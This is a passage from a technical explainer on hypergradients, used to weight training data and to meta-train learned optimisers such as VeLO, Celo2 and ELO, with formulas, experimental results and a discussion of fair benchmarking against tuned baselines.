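One weight per example is useless for examples that arrive later. Driss, Frick and colleagues therefore also computed the weights from a description of each example. If $x_i$ is a list of numbers representing the text, the example's weight is

$$z_i = \log\big(1 + e^{\,u \cdot x_i + b}\big),$$

and the chain rule gives the hypergradient for the new hyperparameters $u$ and $b$:

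$$\frac{dF}{du} = \sum_i \frac{dF}{dz_i} \frac{dz_i}{du}, \qquad \frac{dF}{db} = \sum_i \frac{dF}{dz_i} \frac{dz_i}{db}.$$

An existing language model turned the question and the two answers into 1,536 numbers each, so there were 4,609 hyperparameters regardless of dataset size. On about 45,000 training pairs, this worked about as well as tuning one weight per pair, the method that produced the 0.578 result.

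They then tuned the formula on about 50,000 pairs with the smallest model and used it, without further tuning, to weight a pool about three times as large. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters performed better when trained with these weights than without them. The computationally heavy tuning can therefore be done with a small model and part of the data, at least when the larger models belong to the same family.

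The outer objective can also differ from the training loss. In another experiment, researchers wanted a reward model to rank chatbots in the same order as human voters. Ranks change only in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of the correlation between the two rankings. This approximation provided too little information to train the model directly, and doing so gave a correlation of only 0.33, compared with 0.54 for the standard loss. It did provide enough information to choose the training data. Training on the standard loss and using the approximation only to tune the example weights raised the correlation to 0.63.

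The tuning can still overfit the target set. This happened when the target was 3,000 expert-level questions, after the first few outer steps had lowered the test loss. The researchers used a separate set of 100 examples to decide when to stop each run, so a poor choice of those examples could also affect the result.

### DataRater

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by training a neural network with 50 million parameters to rate text for pre-training language models. During tuning, a softmax turns the ratings in each batch into example weights that add up to 1. The outer objective is the loss on held-out text from the same dataset.

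The Google DeepMind team trained eight language models with 400 million weights each, restarting them periodically so that the ratings would suit different stages of training. They used mixed-mode differentiation to fit the calculation into memory and averaged the resulting updates over the eight models. They then used the ratings only to discard text. The table shows the results for new models with a billion weights. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

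| Dataset | Share discarded | Held-out loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, lightly filtered | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| C4 without cleaning | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
| C4, heavily filtered | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

DataRater helped much more with poorly filtered data. At best, a model reached its usual performance with 46.6 per cent less compute, after subtracting the compute needed to rate the text. Rating is a substantial part of the work: to fill a batch after discarding three quarters of the text, a program has to rate four batches. (The paper's formula gives three, which is only the number of extra batches.)

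Training the rating network took 58.4 per cent as much compute as training a model with a billion weights. Even with the largest saving, it would take two such models to save as much compute as the rating network used. A single much larger model could save enough if the savings carried over, but the experiments included no models with more than a billion weights.

The ratings also depend on the target set. DataRater gave low scores to garbled text and long tables of numbers, but also to non-English text, which makes up less than 3 per cent of the Pile. Discarding that text could be a serious mistake for a multilingual model. Calian and colleagues warn that a target set that underrepresents some groups could lead the network to discard data about them.

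DataRater differentiated through only two training steps, which seems to conflict with the reward-model study's finding about short segments. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight steps, and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. But even eight steps is far shorter than a 120-step segment. Short horizons may be enough to recognise garbled text, which is unhelpful at almost any stage of training. The experiments do not show whether longer segments would have produced better ratings.

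### When the weights collapse

Training a scoring network for longer can make it worse. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, studied this in ScaleBiO, the penalty method that trains one copy of a language model on the training data and another on the training and target data. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much lower the second copy's loss is on example $i$. If the two copies are fixed and the example weights $z_i$ add up to $S$, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

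$$\frac{\Delta_i - \bar\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j z_j \Delta_j.$$

Suppose three examples have $\Delta = 3$, $2$ and $1$ and equal weights. The weighted average is 2, so the first weight rises, the third falls and the second stays the same. This raises the average above 2, so the second weight starts to fall too. Eventually the first example has almost all the weight, and the weights no longer distinguish the second from the third.

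Du and colleagues saw a similar decline in a mixture of mathematics problems and unsafe examples. The scoring network at first learned to identify the unsafe ones, but its accuracy later fell to about 60 per cent. Their solution, TESS, trains the network to predict $\Delta_i$ itself, so the examples no longer compete. It identified 98 per cent of the unsafe examples, including in data it had not seen. The proof covers only fixed models, so it does not show that DataRater must fail this way. It is still a good reason to check the ratings at several points during tuning.

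### Rewarding a text generator

Hypergradients can also guide the creation of new data. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (April 2026) trained a language model to write examples that would change a second model in a chosen way. Training the second model on a whole set of texts gives only one number, which doesn't show which texts were responsible. They therefore gave every text a weight of 1 and used the derivative of the chosen metric $\Phi$ as that text's reward:

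$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial z_i} \bigg|_{z = 1}.$$

Reinforcement learning then makes texts with high rewards more likely. The weights stay at 1, so the second model trains normally.

The generator's task was to paraphrase English Wikipedia articles. When the metric was the second model's performance in German, Spanish, French or Italian, the generator learned to paraphrase in that language, although its instructions never mentioned translation. In another test, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases changed a small patch of its weights so that the signs of the changes formed a scannable QR code. The researchers produced the QR code only once, because each update of the generator required 98,304 paraphrases.

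The method worked only when they differentiated through Adam. It failed with plain gradient descent, even though they tried up to 14 learning rates. The same was true even for a single training step, where the hypergradient for gradient descent is just the comparison of two gradients that simpler filters use.

The formula for Adam shows how different the two can be. In its first step, Adam changes a weight with gradient $g$ by $-\alpha g / \sqrt{g^2 + \varepsilon}$, if the stabilising constant is under the root. The derivative of this change with respect to $g$ is

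$$-\frac{\alpha \varepsilon}{(g^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}}.$$

If $g$ is ten times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, this is about 1,000 times smaller than at $g = 0$. So a text can influence the step mainly through weights with gradients near zero, where it might reverse the direction of the change. The comparison of two gradients doesn't account for this. The result also shows a gap in the theory, because the paper's proof that these rewards approximate the right gradient assumes plain gradient descent.

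Longer horizons helped here too, though less consistently. The researchers tried to write a 42-pixel image of the number 67 into GPT-2's weights, differentiating through 1, 8 or 96 steps. They gave the generator proportionally more updates for the shorter horizons, so that it wrote the same number of texts at every horizon. Only Adam with 96 steps reproduced the image perfectly, and it needed a second attempt with different articles.

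### Simpler filters and their compute

A filter that compares gradients once, before training, needs far less compute than repeatedly differentiating through training. Du and colleagues compared several methods of choosing data for Llama-2-7B from a pool of 197,000 instructions. They scored each method by averaging the model's results on a mathematics test and a programming test. One of these methods, RDS+, ranks examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them resemble those of the target examples.

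| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 21.5 |
| ScaleBiO, one weight per example | 21.7 |
| ScaleBiO, scoring network | 22.5 |
| LESS | 23.9 |
| RDS+ | 24.5 |
| TESS | 26.5 |

Both simple filters beat the earlier methods that learned weights. Learning one weight per example was barely better than random selection, although it took 59.8 hours of tuning, compared with 13.4 for TESS. The table doesn't include metagradient descent or DataRater.

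A rough method of selecting data may be enough for fine-tuning. *LESSER* (2026) uses only the gradients of a model's output layer, and performed about as well as LESS, though the two methods chose largely different examples. Their selections pushed the starting model in similar directions, and most of the benefit appeared early in training. If that holds generally, there is less to gain from differentiating through the rest of the run.

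Of these studies, only the reward-model study plots test loss against compute for both tuned weights and simple filters. On a pool of 77,000 pairs, tuned weights became competitive only after four passes through the data, which took 58.3 GPU-hours. With less compute, a selection method was the better choice. The comparison slightly favours the selection methods because it leaves out the runs needed to decide how much data to keep. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model for every outer step but did not compare their results with those of a simple filter given the same total compute.

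None of these later studies repeats the DataComp or Gemma-2B experiments. The reward-model study supports the approach on a new task, but it shares an author, Andrew Ilyas, with the original paper. Thrush, Park and colleagues also got useful hypergradients from the same method, and they are a largely separate group, although Park has worked with Engstrom and Ilyas. Their experiments test how precisely a model can be changed using generated text, and do not compare ways of selecting existing data.

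## Building and training a learned optimiser

Hypergradients can also tune the update rule itself. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that takes the gradient and other information about a training run and outputs a change to each of the model's weights. (In writing on AI alignment, "learned optimiser" usually has another meaning: a trained model that itself searches for solutions.)

Let $x_t$ be the information about one weight at step $t$, and let $z$ be the optimiser's own parameters. Each inner step is then

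$$w_{t+1} = w_t + f(x_t, z).$$

Gradient descent is the special case in which $x_t$ is the gradient $g_t$, $z$ is the learning rate and $f = -z g_t$. Most designs apply the same $f$ to every weight, so an optimiser with a few hundred parameters can train a model of any size.

In each iteration of meta-training, a program picks a task, trains a model on it for some steps with the current optimiser, estimates the hypergradient of the loss with respect to $z$, and takes an outer step. Meta-training on a single task produces an excellent optimiser for that task, but Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *VeLO* that this rarely saves as much compute as the meta-training uses. The aim is therefore an optimiser that works on tasks that were not used in meta-training.

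### A recurrent network for every weight

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, as the optimiser. The LSTM had two layers of 20 units, and its only input was the gradient for one weight. All the weights shared the LSTM's parameters, but each had its own memory, which could accumulate past gradients much as momentum does.

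They trained the LSTM in runs of 100 steps, backpropagating through unrolls of 20 steps. The outer objective was the sum of the losses at every step, because the final loss alone would have provided no signal until the last unroll. They also avoided second derivatives by treating the gradients as independent of $z$, which is the shortcut of setting the Hessian to zero.

The LSTM beat standard optimisers with tuned learning rates on the kind of task it had trained on, a small MNIST network with 20 hidden units. It also worked when the network had 40 units or a second hidden layer. It failed when the network used the now standard ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, instead of a sigmoid. According to *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), the LSTM worked for 200 steps, but the loss rose dramatically in much longer runs.

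The design also needs a lot of memory. Each LSTM unit stores two numbers, so the optimiser keeps 80 for every weight, compared with two for Adam. For a model with 100 million weights, that is 32 gigabytes instead of 0.8.

### Sharing the work between levels

Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, moved most of the optimiser's work from the level of individual weights to that of tensors (weight matrices or lists of biases) and the whole model. Their optimiser had a 10-unit recurrent network for each weight, a 20-unit one for each tensor, and another 20-unit one for the whole model. The lower networks passed averages of their states upwards and the higher ones sent signals back down, which let the optimiser coordinate the updates of different weights.

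The computation for a model with $N$ weights is roughly proportional to

$$N(B + K^2),$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $K$ is the number of units per weight. The first term is the work of computing the gradient and the second is the work of running the optimiser. With large batches, a small per-weight network therefore adds little to the total time.

The researchers also designed the network so that it had less to learn. Its inputs were averages of the gradient over several timescales, rescaled much as in Adam. Its outputs set the direction and length of each update separately. It could only raise or lower the current step length, which started at a random value between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, so it couldn't just memorise step lengths that suited the meta-training tasks.

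The outer objective was the average logarithm of the loss, which rewards precise convergence because reducing the loss from 0.0001 to 0.000001 counts as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01. To prepare the optimiser for long runs, the researchers drew the number and length of the unrolls from distributions that occasionally produced very large values. The average run had 51 unrolls of 250 steps.

None of the meta-training tasks involved a neural network, but the optimiser still trained two large image classifiers stably for 10,000 to 20,000 steps before it stopped making progress.

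### VeLO

In their 2018 work on unstable meta-training, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed the memory from the per-weight network, leaving an ordinary feedforward network that computed each update from ready-made features such as running averages. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) added an LSTM for each tensor. On the same tasks, this design reached a lower outer loss, in fewer outer steps, than the 2016 LSTM, a modified version of that LSTM, and the feedforward network.

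The learned optimiser was meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks, and using more tasks improved its results on new ones. Evolution strategies replaced backpropagation for meta-training because the outer objective was so jagged. The change also allowed longer unrolls, of 240 to 360 steps at first.

VeLO, published two years later, uses much larger networks for the tensors and a tiny one for the weights. Each tensor has an LSTM with 512 units, which generates the parameters of a feedforward network with two hidden layers of four units each. That small network computes the update for every weight in the tensor. One step of the LSTM takes just over a million multiplications, but that is only about one per weight for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

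The LSTM also receives the training loss and the fraction of training completed, which lets it learn a schedule. The user doesn't have to set a learning rate, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that VeLO needs the total number of training steps in advance.

Metz and colleagues chose the final training loss as the outer objective, which led to lower final losses than using the average loss over training. With this objective, the loss can stall or rise partway through a run. They used evolution strategies on complete training runs. The tasks covered many kinds of network, and their losses had very different scales. The researchers therefore rescaled each task's hypergradient to length 1 before averaging, so that no task could dominate.

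Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) at a time. The total was 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly three million TPU-hours.

The table gives the approximate amount of computation for each design, based on its layer sizes. In a fully connected network, computing the gradient takes about three multiplications per weight for each example, or 384 per weight for a batch of 128.

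| Optimiser | Network for each weight | Multiplications per weight and step | Extra numbers stored per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | A handful | 2 |
| LSTM (2016) | Two recurrent layers of 20 units | 4,900 | 80 |
| Hierarchical (2017) | One recurrent layer of 10 units | Over 300 | 10, plus running averages |
| VeLO (2022) | Two feedforward layers of 4 units | Under 200 | About 4 |
| Celo2 (2026) | Two feedforward layers of 8 units | 300, before orthogonalisation | About 4 |

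### One recipe in full: Celo2

Celo2, from February 2026, needs far less meta-training than VeLO and is simple enough to describe completely. For each weight matrix, a training step works as follows:

1. Update the running averages. There are three of the gradient, with coefficients of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one of its square, with a coefficient of 0.95. There are also averages of the squared gradient over each row and column.
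2. Combine these averages with the gradient and the weight itself to make a list of features for each weight. Divide each feature by its root mean square over the matrix.
3. Feed the features to the small network, which outputs one number per weight. Call the resulting matrix $D$.
4. Orthogonalise $D$, then divide it by its root mean square.
5. Update the weights by $W \leftarrow W - \eta D - \eta \lambda W$, where the user chooses the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$.

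AdamW updates biases and other parameters that are not matrices, and in language models it also updates the embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers.

Rescaling the features gives the network similar inputs whether the gradients are large or small. Rescaling the output prevents the network from learning absolute step sizes that suit only the meta-training tasks. Without this rescaling, the network could take steps far too large or too small on a new model.

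Orthogonalisation makes the update equally strong in all directions, so that a few strong ones don't drown out the rest. The program first scales $D$ to length 1, then repeats this calculation five times:

$$D \leftarrow 3.4445\, D - 4.7750\, (DD^\top) D + 2.0315\, (DD^\top)^2 D.$$

Suppose that the singular values of $D$, which measure its strength in different directions, are 10 and 1. After five repetitions they are 0.70 and 0.71. The optimiser Muon orthogonalises momentum in this way, while Celo2 orthogonalises the network's output. A training step with Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long as one with Adam, but the same time if orthogonalisation is left out.

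Leaving the learning rate to the user also avoids the need for a learned schedule. An earlier version, Celo, had one, and *Celo2* attributes Celo's failure on large tasks to it. A schedule that suits a few hundred steps on a tiny network is unlikely to suit a long run on a large one. However, Celo2 still needs tuning, and the researchers tried seven learning rates for most tasks.

### How Celo2 is trained

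The four meta-training tasks are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The images are 8 by 8 pixels and the classifiers are small, so a run takes very little time.

The program draws the length of each run on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 2,000 steps, so half of the runs last fewer than about 450 steps. After every 50 steps, it estimates the hypergradient with persistent evolution strategies (PES) and updates the optimiser. VeLO's method would allow only one update per complete run. The outer objective is the average loss, which provides a useful signal in every unroll.

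The program also multiplies each classifier's initial weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the optimiser must handle weights and gradients of very different sizes. The four tasks are too similar to provide this range on their own.

Meta-training consists of 100,000 updates and takes 4.5 hours on one GPU. The researchers tested variants of the optimiser by meta-training each one and using it to train a language model with 30 million weights. The table shows the language model's validation loss when trained by a version without orthogonalisation.

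| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.812 |
| No random rescaling of the initial weights | 4.417 |
| No rescaling of the output | 3.961 |
| Rescaling the output only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| 4 units per layer | 4.128 |
| 16 units per layer | 3.857 |
| Separate output for the size of the update | 3.900 |

Random rescaling mattered most. The output scaling helped only when the network had also trained with it. Adding orthogonalisation after meta-training improved results, but including it during meta-training worked better.

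Celo2 learned its parameters from tiny images, but the researchers chose the network's size and the coefficient of 0.95 using results from a language model. The 4.5 hours exclude the time spent training other versions, though the full process still used a tiny fraction of VeLO's compute.

### Learning from the late stages of training

When every run starts from random weights, meta-training spends most of its time on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. The optimiser gets much less training on late steps, where small errors have had time to accumulate. ELO, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, saves promising states and resumes runs from them.

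After each run, the program saves the state from the step with the lowest loss, because training stalled or got worse after that point. The next run resumes from that state with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise starts afresh. Each run covers 100 to 2,000 new steps, so a series of runs can go much further. The furthest step that meta-training reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 10 per cent and 91,221 with 90 per cent. The program also saves the accumulated perturbations that PES uses, so resuming adds no bias to the estimate.

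Resuming this often exposes an untrained optimiser to situations it can't yet handle. ELO therefore starts by imitating an expert, a hand-designed optimiser such as AdamW. At each step, both optimisers propose new weights, $w^E$ from the expert and $w^O$ from the learned optimiser, and training continues from a mixture:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\, w^E + a\, w^O.$$

As $a$ rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training, the outer objective also shifts from matching the expert's updates to lowering the task's loss, so the learned optimiser can eventually outperform the expert.

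The imitation loss is

$$0.7\,(1 - \cos\theta) + 0.3\,\big|\,\|\Delta^E\| - \|\Delta^O\|\,\big|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two updates, $\Delta^E$ and $\Delta^O$. Suppose the expert's update has length 1. An update in the same direction but twice as long has a loss of 0.3, while one of the right length at right angles has a loss of 0.7. The best weighting in a search over nine values put more emphasis on direction.

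Huang and colleagues tested each part by training a small language model with the resulting optimisers:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Resuming without an expert | Much larger and noisier hypergradients, unstable meta-training and poor results |
| Expert without resuming | Stable meta-training and much better results |
| Both | Better still, with a growing advantage late in training |
| Squared error as the imitation loss | Worse than separating direction and length |

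The best expert depended on the learned optimiser's design. For a simple network that updates each weight separately, Adam worked best, probably because such a network can't reproduce Muon's matrix operations. Muon worked best for Celo2, which also orthogonalises its updates.

Small tests can be misleading when choosing the resume probability. On a small image classifier trained for 10,000 steps, 10 per cent worked best. On a language model with 124 million weights, a higher probability worked better, so the researchers chose 80 per cent. Using ELO increased the time to meta-train Celo2 from 5.2 to 6.4 hours on an H100 GPU.

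The ablations suggest that much of the improvement comes from the expert. ELO is therefore partly a way to transfer knowledge from optimisers that people still have to design by hand.

### Mixing past gradients

In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, took a more restrictive approach. Their optimiser, developed at the Korean university KAIST, can only combine past gradients. It divides the weights into groups of up to 256 and gives each group the update

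$$\Delta w = -s \sum_h a_h S_h.$$

Each $S_h$ is an average of the group's gradients over a different stretch of training. The coefficients $a_h$ are positive and add up to 1, and $s$ sets the scale. If the latest gradient is 1, the average of the two before it is −1, and each has a coefficient of 0.5, they cancel and the weight doesn't move. A good optimiser would do this when training bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss.

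The first average contains one gradient, the second up to two, the third up to four, and so on. Six averages cover 63 steps, and 18 cover more than 250,000. Storing the averages still takes much more memory than Adam if the history covers the whole run. In one language model, the optimiser updated 85 million weights and stored 17 averages for them, which took 5.8 gigabytes, compared with 0.7 for Adam. Limiting the history to six averages gave similar results in most of the tests.

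A network with 37,389 parameters sets the coefficients. It receives summaries of each average and of the current weights, and compares them using attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to each other. Because it runs once per group, it can be much larger than a network that runs for every weight.

Meta-training backpropagates through 20 training steps instead of using evolution strategies. The tasks are four classifiers with 2,142 to 8,450 weights. The outer objective is the held-out loss after each step, divided by the loss before the unroll so that every task counts about equally. The program updates the optimiser every 10 steps and restarts the classifiers every 160 steps. It makes only 64 updates, which take 0.87 hours on an Nvidia B200 GPU.

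An unroll of 20 steps should cause short-horizon bias, but the formula for the scale limits the damage:

$$s = 2\,\sigma\big(c + 0.5 \tanh(q)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $c$ is a learned constant and $q$ is an output of the network. If $c$ is zero, $s$ can range only from 0.76 to 1.24. For one group of weights in a graph network, the scale stayed at 0.742 for 500 steps, about as low as the formula allows. That is consistent with short-horizon bias, although one group is too little evidence to be sure.

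Choi and colleagues tested the learned coefficients by making them all equal partway through training. On a small image classifier, this raised the total training loss over the rest of the run by 16 to 17 per cent. On a vision transformer with $s$ fixed at 1, all three runs with learned coefficients finished, while all three with equal coefficients diverged. Attention also helped, as an optimiser trained without it reached only 49 per cent accuracy on one graph task, compared with 79 per cent for the full version.

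### Learning a rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. Besides specifying how to turn a gradient into a step, its algorithms define what the agent should learn to predict and how its behaviour should change after a reward. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used hypergradients to learn these two parts of the algorithm, producing a method known as DiscoRL.

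A neural network takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and produces targets for the agent's actions and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to match these targets by ordinary gradient-based training. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so meta-training can determine what they represent.

If $J$ is the agent's expected reward, the hypergradient with respect to the parameters $z$ of the target network is

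$$\nabla_z J = \nabla_w J(w)\, \frac{dw}{dz}.$$

The program computes the second factor by backpropagating through 20 of the agent's updates. It estimates the first factor from the rewards, using a standard reinforcement-learning method called advantage actor–critic, because a game is not differentiable. The researchers averaged the hypergradient over many agents learning in different environments.

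The rule meta-trained on 57 Atari games scored higher on those games than any earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a stronger test because its 16 games had played no part in meta-training. Meta-training on 103 environments improved the rule's performance on other unseen tasks. The 20-update window leaves out longer-term effects, but it was evidently long enough for meta-training to find a very good rule.

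### What learned optimisers learn

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, examined four recurrent optimisers, each trained on a different task: linear regression, Rosenbrock's function, a small classification problem and MNIST. Their only input was the gradient, so they had to learn any more elaborate technique themselves. All four achieved a lower average training loss than momentum, RMSProp (an adaptive method similar to Adam) and Adam, even when those three were tuned by searching over 2,500 settings for each task.

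The researchers examined what an optimiser does by freezing its memory and plotting the update against the gradient. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line, and the learning rate sets its slope. With momentum, past gradients shift the line up or down. Adaptive methods change its slope. The learned optimisers did all of these things at different times.

Their lines also flattened at both ends, which is a soft form of gradient clipping. For example, the rule $-0.1\tanh(g)$ behaves like a learning rate of 0.1 for small gradients but never moves a weight by more than 0.1. The optimiser trained on Rosenbrock's function, which has very steep walls, often used the flat part, while the one trained on linear regression rarely did.

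Momentum showed up in the mathematics of the memory. Let $h_t$ be the memory's state. Without any gradient, it settles at a fixed point $h^*$, and close to that point

$$h_{t+1} - h^* \approx J(h_t - h^*) + b\, g_t,$$

where $J$ and $b$ contain the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state and the gradient. Along each eigenvector of $J$, the state shrinks by a constant factor at every step and adds a multiple of the new gradient. This is exactly how momentum works, with the eigenvalue as the momentum coefficient. In some optimisers, a single eigenvalue matched the best coefficient from the search, and their performance matched that of momentum too.

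Two of the optimisers had learned a learning-rate schedule. Their memory started away from the fixed point and drifted towards it even when the gradient was zero, changing the slope of the update along the way. Separately, large gradients pushed the memory into regions where the slope was lower. RMSProp also takes smaller steps after large gradients, but by dividing by a running average.

The MNIST optimiser had a lower effective learning rate for biases than for weights, and a higher rate for later layers than for earlier ones. The optimiser had no information about layers, so it may have been responding to differences in the size of their gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation.

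These were small optimisers trained on one task each, so the analysis doesn't show how VeLO or Celo2 works. But it helps explain why the later per-weight networks can be so small. They receive running averages of the gradient as inputs, so they don't need their own memory to produce momentum.

Learned optimisers can also acquire biases that their users did not ask for. Metz and colleagues (2020) ran theirs on the loss $(x-y)^2/2$, which is zero wherever $x = y$. Adam moved to the nearest point on that line. The learned optimiser also moved to the line but then drifted along it towards the origin, as if the loss included a penalty on large weights. Its outer objective had been validation loss, so it had probably learned to shrink weights because smaller ones generalise better. This may help on many tasks, but the optimiser is no longer minimising only the loss that the user specified.

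## Testing a learned optimiser against tuned baselines

A learned optimiser is worth using only if it trains new models better than a well-tuned hand-designed optimiser. This is hard to establish because the result depends heavily on how well researchers tune the baseline.

### What a fair test needs

Every optimiser should get the same tuning budget, usually the same number of trial runs, over a range of settings that suits it. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should extend beyond it. Every run also has to finish, because the loss often drops sharply as the learning rate decays, and the ranking of two optimisers can change near the end. The test models should include architectures not used in meta-training. Some should also be far larger than the meta-training models, since people most want to speed up the training of large models.

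A comparison needs to measure time as well as steps, because a learned optimiser does more work per step. At 1.3 times Adam's time per step, Celo2 would take 17 per cent longer to reach a given loss even if it needed 10 per cent fewer steps. Celo2 also needs more memory. For a model with 1.3 billion weights at 32-bit precision, the weights and the optimiser's state take about 26 gigabytes with Celo2 and 16 with Adam.

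Timings also depend on the software. Janson, Thérien and colleagues rewrote two learned optimisers for GPUs in *PyLO*, a 2026 software library. Training a vision transformer in batches of 32 then sped up from 50 to 191 images per second with VeLO, and from 39 to 206 with a simpler learned optimiser. The original code was slower because it ran each small operation separately and kept moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The optimiser's share of training time shrinks as batches get larger, so a test with small batches exaggerates the overhead.

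### How weak baselines inflate gains

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 hand-designed optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier papers had claimed that several of these optimisers trained models twice as fast as AdamW. Many of those papers used the AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only that rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

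To measure a speed-up, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss for different amounts of training data $D$:

$$L(D) = aD^{-b} + c.$$

They then calculated how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss, and divided by the amount that optimiser had used.

For example, suppose AdamW's loss is $3 + 1/\sqrt{D}$, with $D$ in billions of tokens (word pieces). After 4 billion tokens, AdamW reaches 3.50 and a new optimiser reaches 3.45. AdamW would need $1/0.45^2 = 4.94$ billion tokens to reach 3.45, so the speed-up is $4.94/4 = 1.23$. If bad settings make AdamW need twice as much data to reach any given loss, the measured speed-up rises to 2.47.

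The researchers tuned one setting at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest model. Using identical settings for every optimiser would have been unfair because the best values differ. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

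With proper tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon, multiply the gradient by matrices. Their speed-up fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved results on other tasks. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the largest model scored 67.0 per cent with Muon and 67.2 per cent with AdamW.

The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best at up to four times the usual 20 or so tokens per weight, but two other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. The best optimiser at one model size and data budget can therefore be worse than others at a different size or budget. None of the 11 optimisers was learned, but tests of learned optimisers use the same baselines and can go wrong in the same ways.

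### VeLO's claims and their re-evaluation

VeLO, which took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train, was supposed to need no tuning. Metz and colleagues reported in 2022 that it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of their own test tasks, and 16 times as fast on 14 per cent. They also reported that it beat tuned Adam on tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimisers run by the industry group MLCommons.

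In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently on four AlgoPerf workloads. They compared it with five standard optimisers left at their default settings, and this lack of tuning should have favoured VeLO. The table gives the training loss after a fixed number of steps.

| Workload | VeLO | Best standard optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1229 | 0.1220 |
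| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |

VeLO performed best only on molecules. On ImageNet, it had the lowest validation loss, but its training loss was more than twice Adam's. Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than the standard optimisers.

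AlgoPerf measures speed as the time an optimiser takes to reach a target. To set the target, the benchmark records each optimiser's median result after 75 per cent of the time budget and takes the best of these. It then combines the workloads into one score. Let $\rho(\tau)$ be the fraction of workloads on which an optimiser takes at most $\tau$ times as long as the fastest one. The score is the average of this fraction up to some limit $r$:

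$$B = \frac{1}{r-1} \int_1^r \rho(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

With $r = 4$, an optimiser that is fastest on half the workloads and never reaches the target on the others scores 0.5, while one that takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest optimiser on every workload scores 0.83. The score therefore rewards reliability, which matters for an optimiser meant to work on any workload.

VeLO's results depended heavily on its one setting, the planned number of steps. VeLO missed the training target for advertisements when this number matched the full time budget, but reached it in 6,088 seconds with 75 per cent of that number. For molecules, only the higher number worked, because the lower one made VeLO settle too quickly on a poor solution. VeLO missed the training targets for MRI scans and ImageNet with both numbers.

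Four workloads are too few to show how VeLO performs on average. But the results undermine the argument for spending 4,000 TPU-months on meta-training, which depends on saving compute later. If VeLO trained models four times as fast, users would save that much compute once they had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of ordinary training. With a speed-up of 1.1, they would have to replace 44,000 TPU-months.

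### Wider, deeper and longer tasks

Many learned optimisers fail on models wider than those used in meta-training. *µLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with μP, the rescaling that lets people transfer learning rates from small models to large ones. It applied μP to the updates of VeLO's design and of a simpler one that uses the same small network for every weight. Meta-training used only simple image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, in runs of 1,000 steps, and took 100 GPU-hours for the simpler design. The tests covered larger classifiers, vision transformers and language models. The table ranks six optimisers by training loss after 5,000 steps, averaged over five tasks, where 1 is best.

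| Optimiser | Rank at width 2,048 | Rank at the largest widths |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Adam with μP | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| VeLO's design | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Simple design | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| VeLO's design with μP | 2.4 | 2.0 |
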